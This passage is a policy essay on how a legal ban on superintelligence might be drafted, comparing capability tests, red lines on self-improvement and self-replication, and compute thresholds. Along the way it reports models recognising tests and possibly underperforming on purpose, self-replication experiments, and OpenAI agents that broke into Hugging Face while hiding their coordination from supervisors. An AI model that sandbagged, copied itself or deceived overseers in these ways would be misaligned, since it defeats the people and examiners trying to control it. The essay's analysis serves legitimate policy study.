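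The UK definition has a similar weakness. "Circumvent" is a low bar, since even a burglar can circumvent the police, so the requirement of "serious damage" to national security does nearly all the narrowing. Section 3 also does not require the system to act on its own. By contrast, ControlAI's definition of precursor skills such as hacking counts only what a system can do with merely nominal human involvement, and the data-centre amendment includes the word "autonomously". A hostile state's hacking program, directed throughout by human officers, could therefore count as a superintelligence under Section 3 if it could blind the intelligence services, even if it had no general intelligence. Few people would call such a program superintelligent, though many would be glad to see it banned. The bill makes it more likely that the definition would cover such a program by defining AI broadly, as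 any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

The bill also binds the Crown, so it applies to Britain's own forces. If the Ministry of Defence commissioned an AI that could disable an enemy's command network, the AI could presumably disable the British one too, and so might count as a superintelligence under the bill. If Britain then secured its networks well enough, the program would become lawful without any change to its code.

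On present evidence, no public model comes near meeting the MIRI test. It is less clear whether any meets the looser definitions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped human oversight for a time, which meets one condition of the amendment, but they did not upend international stability. The amendment joins its conditions with "and", so escaping oversight is not enough. A rough definition is also easier to tolerate in the amendment than in a prohibition, because a minister would apply it during an emergency, with some evidence of what the system was doing. Under a prohibition, developers need to know in advance what they must not build.

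### The five cases

Applied to the five imagined projects, the wordings give these results.

| Project | Matches humans across a broad range | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Could overpower humanity or the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record run | Banned, if present models already qualify | Nobody knows until the run is over | Nobody knows, perhaps not even then |
| Efficient method | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
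| Automated laboratory | Banned, if its models already qualify | Lawful until it builds something far better | Lawful, unless the whole laboratory counts as one system |
| Protein model | Lawful | Lawful | Almost certainly lawful |
| Small team | Probably banned, along with the open model | Lawful | Probably lawful |

Every wording correctly excludes the protein model, because each requires either breadth or dangerous power. The real equivalent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Lord Tarassenko called it narrow superintelligence in the House of Lords because it already outperforms all humans, but only in its own field.

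No wording of a capability definition would also cover the university group's efficient method, because such a definition describes a system and the group has produced a paper. A law could stop the group only with a rule about research or precursors.

A ban on superintelligence most needs to settle in advance whether a company may start a training run larger than any before it. Only the broadest comparison with humans settles this, and only because it already bans the previous model. Under the stricter comparison and the harm tests, the company has to guess what its training run will produce.

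### Too early or too late

If a ban defines superintelligence by comparison with humans, a definition loose enough to apply before superintelligence exists will also cover useful products. Tightening it to exclude those products means it applies only after someone has built a superintelligence. A definition based on a system's ability to destroy humanity avoids this trade-off, but nobody could prove that ability conclusively before the system used it. Enforcement would therefore rest on forecasts, which the developer's experts would dispute.

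One reply is that the law often restricts dangerous things without requiring anyone to demonstrate the harm. Since 2017, British firearms law has counted a barrelled weapon as lethal if it can fire a missile with more than one joule of energy at the muzzle. In the debate on Parallel Parliament, Lord Hunt gave a precedent for acting before a technology arrives. Baroness Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit for experiments on human embryos when laboratories could keep embryos alive for only two days. Both examples support legislating early, but they depended on having something to measure, such as joules or days. Ballistics connects the energy of a pellet to the wound it makes, and AI developers have no reliable equivalent. At most, these precedents suggest basing an AI law on something easier to count than capability.

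Supporters of the drafts can also answer that the rules on precursors would govern developers day to day, while the definition of superintelligence mainly states the law's purpose and identifies the gravest offence. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the drafts define precursors by reference to superintelligence. ControlAI's draft defines a precursor skill as one in which growing proficiency is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system". The American bill covers characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. If nobody is sure what counts as superintelligence, people will disagree about what counts as a precursor. ControlAI reduces the problem by requiring ministers to name the skills, so that developers can consult a list.

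A drafter could instead require a system to meet both kinds of test. Sanders's own description on X, a mind both smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control, does this, as do the requirements in the 2025 Senate bill. A ban that applied when either test was met would cover today's chatbots if the human comparison were loose, while a ban that required both would probably spare them. Each added condition, though, is one more thing to prove and gives developers another way to avoid the ban. A company might keep an employee clicking "approve" all day so that it could deny that its system was autonomous. ControlAI anticipates this in its rule on precursor skills, which disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". But if one of the conditions is the power to overthrow a state, proving all of them is at least as hard as proving that one.

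Lord Tarassenko thinks a moratorium would be unenforceable and would not rely on a single threshold. He asked the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI at the step from level 1 to level 2, including a legal duty on companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute for safety testing. Misjudging a model's level does less harm if it leads to an inspection than if it leads to a prison sentence. This approach would suit people who expect gradual progress, but it offers little to those who think one unexpected jump could be irreversible, since a model could skip several levels between inspections.

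People with that fear may accept a definition that covers too much, since one that includes current AI systems gives them the margin they want. The harm from an overly broad restriction depends heavily on how long it lasts. Marcus could accept a broad pause of several years while researchers work on alignment and regulation, but not a permanent ban. For someone with his view, the Sanders-Casar bill is precise about the wrong restriction. Its temporary pause, Stan reports, applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which a company can calculate before training, while its permanent ban depends on a comparison with human performance that experts already disagree about.

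## Testing whether a system has crossed a capability line

To enforce a capability definition, somebody has to measure what a model can do. An examiner could try this before training, during training, or after the model is finished. Later tests reveal more, but they are less useful for enforcing a ban on development because the forbidden system may already exist by then.

In their notes to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues say they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They limit computation instead, because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities.

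### Before training

Developers can predict a model's average loss fairly well. Loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token of text that it has not seen. It usually falls smoothly as training computation grows, roughly according to

loss ≈ E + A / Cᵇ

where C is the training computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and b are positive numbers. The developer estimates E, A and b from a series of small runs, then extends the curve to the large one.

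A ban would concern particular abilities, such as breaking into a bank's network, and these follow the curve much less reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to see whether the loss of small models predicts how larger ones perform on specific tasks. They found a close fit to a simple linear trend only 39% of the time, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), some abilities appear suddenly, others decline as models grow, and a few decline and then recover, so a regulator who had seen only the initial decline would wrongly expect it to continue.

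Some sudden jumps in measured capability come from how success is scored. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes about 1% of its attacks. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Scoring individual steps would show steady progress where scoring whole attacks would show a leap. Better measures like this remove some of the irregularity, but not all of it.

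More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* cites research in which models with the same loss had the same abilities, even with different network designs, as long as they were trained on the same data. A company that repeated its last recipe on a larger scale could therefore forecast much of what the new model could do. But the record run, the first of the five test cases, would probably use new data as well.

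*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts other models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for an older method. A law with a sensible margin could tolerate errors of that size. But the predictor partly relies on the accuracy a model has shown earlier in training, so it cannot help decide whether a run should start. It also needs tasks that examiners can score, and no one has a series of scores for a model's ability to overpower a state.

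At least one proposal has relied partly on forecasts of a model's capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the campaign group PauseAI included models with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4" in its threshold. PauseAI warned that this part might be hard to enforce.

### During training

During training, developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, which let an examiner test the model before it is finished. The MIRI draft still allows medium-sized training runs, but its technical body could demand checkpoints from them. If it found "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could order a pause to that run or to a whole class of runs.

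If abilities grow gradually, testing the model after every tenth of the training computation should be nearly as good as a forecast. A sudden jump in ability could still happen between two tests.

A checkpoint can also score below its actual ability, because it usually has not had the post-training that teaches a model to operate software or work through a long problem. Inspectors would have to do that training themselves or allow for the low scores. The automated laboratory also goes months without training anything large, so it has no new checkpoint to hand over during that time.

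### After training

Most outside testing happens once a model is finished. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability, but it also found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

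This worked well as a product safety check, but it would have come too late to enforce a ban on development, since the model existed at least three weeks before its release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI had also been using the model internally. Under a capability ban, a company acting in good faith could learn from its test results that it had already committed a crime.

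### Abilities that examiners miss

A model's score depends partly on the instructions and software the examiner gives it. On ARC-AGI-3, a standard set of puzzles for comparing models, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A law that banned models scoring above 80% would have banned this one only if the examiner used the adapter.

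Further training can bring out more ability, as it does for the small team in the fifth test case. Safeguards can also hide an ability, so SecureBio also tested a version without any biological safeguards. Although a high score on a sound test shows that a model has an ability, a low score may mean only that these examiners didn't find it. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

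### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects later versions to always recognise them unless the company changes course.

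A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, so its low score would not show that it lacked the ability.

It is unclear how often models distort results by recognising that they are being tested. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show whether they act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

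More realistic tests are harder for a system to recognise. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests with 99.72% probability, and that the company sharply lowered this figure by recreating real usage. Realistic tests are easier to build for everyday work than for the abilities most relevant to a ban, because examiners can recreate ordinary programming work from real records but have no records of an AI overthrowing a government.

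### A law with one number

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The benchmark is now saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 100% for the model on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

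If a legislature had banned any model scoring above 50% on Tier 4 in July 2025, the line would have seemed far away, since the best model scored 5%. Fourteen months later, the law would have banned GPT-6 Astra, despite gaps in its abilities such as the video editor's job. Raising the line to 99% would make Astra lawful again, but the test would then be nearly useless as a warning, because even a much more capable model could score at most 2.4 points higher than Astra.

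Training to the test could make its results misleading in both directions. A laboratory could train a narrow mathematics program on thousands of similar problems until it passed 50%, and the law would ban the program even though it could do nothing else. Companies now gain from high scores, but under this law a company with a general model would want to score just below 50%. It could leave advanced mathematics out of the training data and still build a system that was excellent at hacking and manipulation.

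Or a developer could keep the mathematics and train the model to get half the problems wrong. An examiner who saw only the answers could not tell this model from one that could not solve them, though a little more training might restore the right answers.

Each of these failures has a partial repair.

| Failure | Repair | Difficulty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Replace each test before scores reach the top | Somebody has to decide where the line falls on the new test |
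| Training to the test | Use secret questions on many different skills | Questions can leak, and companies can still practise on similar ones |
| Deliberate underperformance | Let examiners retrain the model and remove its safeguards | Examiners need the parameters and nearly as much skill as the developer |

Replacement tests are getting harder to relate to human ability. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, a set of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Every human would have scored zero on the day Epoch chose them. The benchmark can rank very strong models, but it cannot show whether a model "matches" human performance, which is the standard in the Sanders-Casar summary.

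### A basket of tests with a margin

A law could combine many tests so that no single one decided the result. The Epoch Capabilities Index already combines benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. If the law set its limit at 168, Astra would be legal under the overall score but illegal if the law used the mathematics score instead.

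A ban aimed at danger is safer if it counts each skill separately, because a model that is poor at law or accounting may still be very good at hacking. But this also produces more false alarms. Suppose a set of five tests is used, each of which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and one positive result is enough for a ban, the set misses only about one in 3,000 dangerous models (0.2⁵), but it bans 23% of harmless ones (1 − 0.95⁵). The errors may well not be independent, though. If a company has trained its model to do badly on anything that resembles an exam, all five tests could fail together, and the set would be little better than one test.

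A law can allow for abilities that examiners miss by setting its line lower, with a margin for error. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points. If that were the largest gap expected, a law meant to catch every model able to reach 90% would have to set its line at 53% under the standard setup. It would then also ban models that could never score above 53%. More skilled examiners would allow a smaller margin, so paying for good examiners would keep some harmless models from being banned.

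### The case for capability tests

Even with these errors, lawmakers have good reason to consider capability tests, because the tests measure something close to the actual danger. They would not flag the protein model and could flag the small team's model, regardless of how much computation either used. If the university group published its efficient method, a limit on computation would immediately become weaker, while a limit on hacking ability would remain as strict as before.

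Companies already use capability lines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels for dangerous abilities. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI combines public and private benchmarks with expert judgement to decide whether a model has reached a level. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels in biology.

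This wording is more useful to a drafter than a comparison with "human cognition", since it names tasks that an examiner can set. Experts must still decide what "many" and "well-defended" mean. The larger difference from a ban is that a model can cross the line and still be released. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, strengthened its safeguards and released it. If the same finding made the model illegal, a company that assessed its own models would have a powerful reason to place them just below the line, so the law would need outside examiners.

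Testing would also need to keep up with new models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the company's three new models High for AI self-improvement. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level.

No test gives certainty, so the law must also say who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two answers. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough that policymakers would agree to stop development, such as a controlled trial of whether an AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence that their systems are safe. Under Righetti's approach, a model that might be dangerous stays lawful until someone proves that it is, which suits people who expect warning signs. Miotti and Wasil's approach, if applied before training begins, would stop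 the record run almost as surely as an outright ban, because its engineers cannot predict what the model will be able to do.

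## Banning self-improvement, self-replication and other specific functions

A law can avoid the need to measure general intelligence by banning AI systems from doing, or being able to do, specific things, such as copying themselves onto other computers or designing their own successors. Campaigners call these limits red lines. To apply a ban on self-copying, a court would decide whether a system had copied itself or could do so, without having to compare it with the best human mathematician.

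### From red lines to legal clauses

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that they met in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 and issued a statement signed by Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, among others. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines and describes the list as incomplete. The first rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.

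The five lines do not all work the same way. The line on copying covers what a system is "able to" do, so a system that could copy itself would violate it even if it never had. Under the line on power, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", so a system that could seize power but never tried would comply.

Later in 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Its first phase includes a simpler rule, that no AI may improve another AI. ControlAI limited the rule to "found systems", which a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, rather than code written by people. This exempts most ordinary software, but neural networks are trained by mathematical optimisation, so every modern chatbot is a found system. Read literally, the rule would forbid using a chatbot to help develop the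 next one.

In September 2025 more than 200 former heads of state, scientists and others signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The call does not name any red lines. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gave two examples, AI that impersonates a human and AI that replicates itself. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not agreed on any red lines.

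The two bills go further. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to list four precursor skills (hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology) and one accelerant, automated AI research. In the United States, Casar described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The American column below also uses the sponsors' announcement and summary, and Reason's account of the bill.

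| Function | Beijing statement | UK draft | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Improving itself without human approval and assistance | Automated AI research with "material autonomy" | Modifying its own functions; automating or greatly accelerating AI research |
| Replication | Copying itself without human approval and assistance | Not listed | Absent from the sponsors' announcement and summary |
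| Weapons | Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | Independently designing, making or obtaining them | Uplifting their design |
| Hacking | Autonomous attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Independently gaining unauthorised access | Unauthorised cyberattacks |
| Deception | Misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | Persuading people into seriously harmful acts | Deceiving humans |
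| Gaining or keeping power | Unduly increasing its power and influence | Independently obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure or staff | Subverting shutdown commands |

In the deception row, the wording determines which systems a ban would cover. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and so does a chatbot that plays the murderer in a detective game. The Beijing statement excludes both by covering only a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it might cross another line. ControlAI's draft also excludes them, by requiring a foreseeable and serious harm. Casar's phrase, as reported, has no such limit, though the bill may contain one.

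The American sponsors have also given different accounts of what would happen to a system with a listed function. Casar told reporters that the bill bans it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders included "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban, but under the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new department would supervise the removal of those abilities. Stan reports that a longer summary treats self-modification only as a warning sign. Depending on the account, a company whose model could rewrite part of its own software might have to scrap the model, remove the ability or just accept closer scrutiny. The bill could reconcile these accounts by banning a model only if its developer fails to remove the ability.

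### Degrees of self-improvement

AI developers have automated parts of their work for years. A tuning program tries hundreds of settings, such as how far to shift the parameters at each step of training, and keeps whichever works best. Models write training examples for other models, grade their answers, and write much of the code that runs the experiments. EM360Tech reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI was already speeding up parts of the company's AI development and that the human role was narrowing.

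In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

People still chose those tasks and decided what to do with the results. Suppose a small research project consists of five such tasks in a row, each of which must succeed on the first attempt, independently of the others. At a 46% success rate per task, agents would complete about 2% of projects. At March's rate they would have completed under 0.1%, and at 90% they would complete 59%. These figures are probably too low, because real agents can notice a mistake and try again, but they suggest how a company could move from automated tasks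 to automated projects without any single dramatic advance.

The table applies four possible wordings to six practices, from the most routine to the most autonomous.

| Practice | Any AI that improves AI | Improvement without human approval and assistance | "Material autonomy" in the UK draft | Closed loop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program tunes the settings for training | Banned, if the program counts as AI | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
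| A model writes or grades training examples | Banned | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| AI writes code that engineers asked for | Banned | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Agents finish research tasks without help | Banned | Doubtful, since people approve but do not assist | Lawful if people settled the method first | Lawful |
| Agents choose and run whole projects | Banned | Banned | Banned unless a person approves each stage beforehand | Lawful while people decide what to train next |
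| A system trains its successor, which then does the same | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The broadest wording would outlaw ordinary work at AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices. It would also stop useful safety work, such as using one model to find another's faults so that engineers can correct them, because that is also AI improving AI. Casar's phrase about a system modifying its own functions is equally broad. An agent that writes itself a small program to read an unfamiliar type of file has arguably modified its functions, although the sponsors presumably meant something like a system changing its own parameters or switching off its safeguards.

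The second column is based on what a laboratory does. Taken literally, the Beijing wording is stricter because it forbids a system that could improve itself on its own, even if its owner always asks a person first.

The law professor Peter Salib doubts that self-improvement deserves this much attention. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), he argues that a capable AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor, because it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. He warns that rules aimed at an unlikely danger could delay innovation, including safety breakthroughs, and draw attention away from more likely dangers. However, his argument is about what an AI would choose, and in an automated laboratory the company makes that choice and would presumably train its agents to cooperate. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to banning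 a system because it could improve itself than to banning a company from using it to do so.

### What counts as human approval

Narrower wordings mostly require a person to be involved in the process. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses the Beijing line and finds that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. It proposes four minimum safeguards for laboratories that automate their research.

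ControlAI's draft defines automated AI research more specifically, as the objective of enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with material autonomy. It lists six kinds of work, including choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, making training data and designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage". So an agent may suggest every idea in a project as long as somebody approves each stage before it starts.

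The draft doesn't say how closely that person must review each stage. Suppose an automated laboratory reaches 1,000 material stages a day. The company would need 21 reviewers working eight-hour days if each review took ten minutes, but only one if each took ten seconds. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines precursor skills such as hacking. That rule applies only to the section on skills, however, and the separate section on automated research has no equivalent. A court might imply one, but adding the same words to that section would be safer.

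If reviewers have to examine the work properly, the approval requirement prevents research from going faster than people can understand it. For anyone who fears a software intelligence explosion, this is arguably the requirement's most useful effect. Companies would press to define the stages as broadly as possible to avoid this limit. A laboratory that treated a three-month programme as one stage could get a single approval in January and let the agents run until April without further review.

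### Closed loops and speed limits

A ban on closed loops alone would cover AI that builds its successors with no people involved, the precursor that Narayanan wants governments to monitor closely. It would not restrict current practice, which should make it easier to pass, but it would also be easy to avoid. A company could keep one employee to start the next training run every month, and if AI agents do all the intellectual work in between, she would hardly slow them. A drafter could make the ban depend on what the person contributes, but that leads back to the problem of approval.

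Some proposals would limit the speed directly. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, suggests building the limit into AI chips. A chip could prevent a model from running faster than a set rate, or could allow only a fixed amount of computation before its owner needs permission again. A rate limit per model would be easy to check but would not be enough, because a hundred copies running at the limit do as much work as one copy running a hundred times as fast. The essay also proposes chips that connect only to approved chips, which would limit how many copies could work together.

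Other proposals concern the pace of progress. Anthropic's June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, called for developers to have a verifiable way to slow or pause if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. That threshold has no unit of measurement, but a legislature could supply one, for instance by limiting how many points a company's best model may gain in a year on a combined index of tests. The company could still train a much better model and show the examiners a weaker one.

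IFP, an American think tank on innovation policy, has worked on a deliberately "paced" form of automated research, which might still improve AI much faster than today. It proposes 23 preparatory measures instead of a prohibition, starting with openness about how far companies have automated their research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, says the measures are intended to give governments more options later, such as steering computing power and talent towards new uses of AI. Openness would also help legislators draft a later ban, because they can hardly tell which wording would stop automated research if they do not know how much of the research AI agents already do.

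### Replication and how examiners test for it

An AI system replicates autonomously when it starts a working copy of itself and keeps it running without human help. The danger is that people could switch off the original and leave the copies running.

The title of a December 2024 study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, refers to the Beijing statement. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate. A trial succeeded if a separate live copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. BGR reports that the models dealt with obstacles, for example by stopping programs that conflicted with the copy or restarting the computer. The researchers called replication without human assistance an "early signal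 for rogue AIs".

The study tested only part of what a runaway system would need. Anyone could already download the two models, so they didn't have to steal their own parameters from a guarded server. They also didn't have to pay for a computer. RepliBench, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers more of the process. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test obtaining resources, getting the parameters out, installing them on new machines and staying there. With ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could rent cloud computers and copy parameters from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

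By December 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time in the institute's replication tests, compared with 5% for the best model in 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute had not seen a model try to replicate unprompted, and it thought an attempt outside the laboratory was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved greatly in the year since, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

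All these experiments measured models' ability to copy themselves. On a literal reading, the Meta and Alibaba models crossed the Beijing line in 2024, since they could do this without assistance. A ban on the act of copying without approval would not have applied to them, because a researcher told the model to copy itself in each trial. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as its example, which also suggests a ban on the act rather than the ability.

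Someone who expects warning signs could accept a ban on the act of self-replication, with penalties for owners who let it happen. But if a single escaped system might be fatal, the law has to restrict the ability to self-replicate, which would cover many systems that have never copied themselves. Engineers want AI agents that can rent a server, install a large program and fix the errors, and an agent with those skills can also install a copy of itself if it has access to its own parameters. A developer cannot easily remove one ability and keep the other, but it can deny the agent that access, unless the model is open. A workable rule might therefore forbid running a system that has both the skills and the access.

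A ban on the act of self-replication also needs an exception for routine copying. When more people use a chatbot, the company's software automatically starts more copies of the model, and nobody approves each one. An engineer approved the general rule beforehand, and a sensible court would accept that as authorisation, but "explicit human approval" could also be read to require approval of each copy.

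### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In the most discussed loss of control so far, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident involved no self-improvement and, apparently, no replication. According to Sanders's office, which dates the disclosure to July 2026, the agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Axios reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

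Neither account describes the agents as training a model, changing their own parameters or copying themselves, so a ban on self-improvement and replication alone would not have covered them. Longer lists of banned functions would have covered them at least partly. The agents plainly had the hacking ability listed in the UK draft, which is to "independently gain unauthorised access". It is doubtful that they crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which requires serious financial losses or equivalent harm. They came closer to crossing the Beijing line on deception, because they hid their coordination for nearly two weeks, but a court would have to decide whether doing so once counts as "consistently" misleading their designers.

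The incident is still a good argument for defining a ban by specific functions, because investigators could read the messages and trace the break-in without deciding whether the agents were more intelligent than people, individually or together. But they did so afterwards. If the intruder had been a system able to take over, a rule against break-ins would have applied too late. A rule against the ability to break in would have depended on someone testing for it beforehand, and such tests are uncertain.

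### Routes that no list mentions

Participants in an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work, and even supporters saw problems. One participant explained the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant feared that drawing lines too early would handicap beneficial development.

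Suppose a law prohibited agents that complete more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That limit is concrete, and by OpenAI's figures its agents would be just under it, at 46%. But the result depends on which tasks the examiner includes. The same agents would score well over half if most of the tasks were monitoring training runs, and far below half if most were writing code for serving models. An agent that failed two tasks in three but had one excellent idea a month might also speed up AI research more than one that reliably did routine work.

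A list also leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of. The UK draft omits replication, as well as recognising and evading safety tests, though ministers could add both. A larger gap is that developers might reach superintelligence by training a record-sized model, with people doing all the research, and no rule on self-improvement or replication would stop them. The Beijing signatories seem to have recognised this, since they also asked for compulsory registration of models and training runs above set thresholds of computation or ability.

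Adding functions to a ban closes some gaps but also covers more ordinary software. ControlAI's draft requires developers to take precautions against material improvement in the listed skills, and these precautions extend to other abilities "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in them. Programming is an obvious candidate, because a model that can repair software can usually find ways to attack it. A company improving a coding assistant could therefore come under rules meant for hacking. The draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, so the company might only need to filter its training data and run some tests.

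### The automated laboratory and the small team

This approach handles the automated laboratory, the third test case, better than it handles the other projects. The work the laboratory's models do matches the UK draft's description of automated research almost item by item. The draft covers that work however much computation it uses, so it would apply even though the laboratory trains nothing large for months. The company could continue lawfully if its staff approved each material stage in advance, and an inspector could check this by comparing the dates of the approvals with the dates of the experiments. The Beijing wording would also require the staff to assist. A ban on closed loops would probably not apply to the laboratory until it let its models train and adopt a successor without human approval.

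The fifth case is less clear. A rule against self-improvement does not apply to what the small team does by hand, because people are then improving the AI. If they ask a chatbot to write the training script, as most programmers now would, the broadest wording covers them but the narrower ones do not. The ability to work longer without supervision is not one of the UK draft's four skills, but it could make the model better at hacking, which would trigger the rules on precautions. The team probably breaks a ban on the ability to replicate as soon as its agent can operate a server, because the parameters are already public. The developer that published the original model may have broken that ban earlier.

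A drafter could cover the team by adding long unsupervised work to the list of banned functions. But the ban would then also cover most commercial agents, because they are sold for their ability to do such work.

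## Using training compute as the legal line

Skills and functions are hard to define in a statute, and somebody has to test for them. A drafter can avoid both problems by limiting the computation used to train a model. This limit, called a compute threshold, is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer who trains a model with more than that number either breaks the law or takes on extra duties.

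### Why drafters count computation

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so computation can stand in for capability, and a developer knows the amount before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that a limit on computation also holds back models with dangers that nobody has anticipated and that examiners therefore cannot test for.

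Computation also requires physical chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. An inspector can count the chips in a building and calculate the most training that could have happened there in a month, but has no comparable way to measure a model's ability to deceive people. Aguirre likewise argues in *Keep the Future Human* that computation is far easier to control than the abilities of unpredictable software.

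### Counting the FLOP

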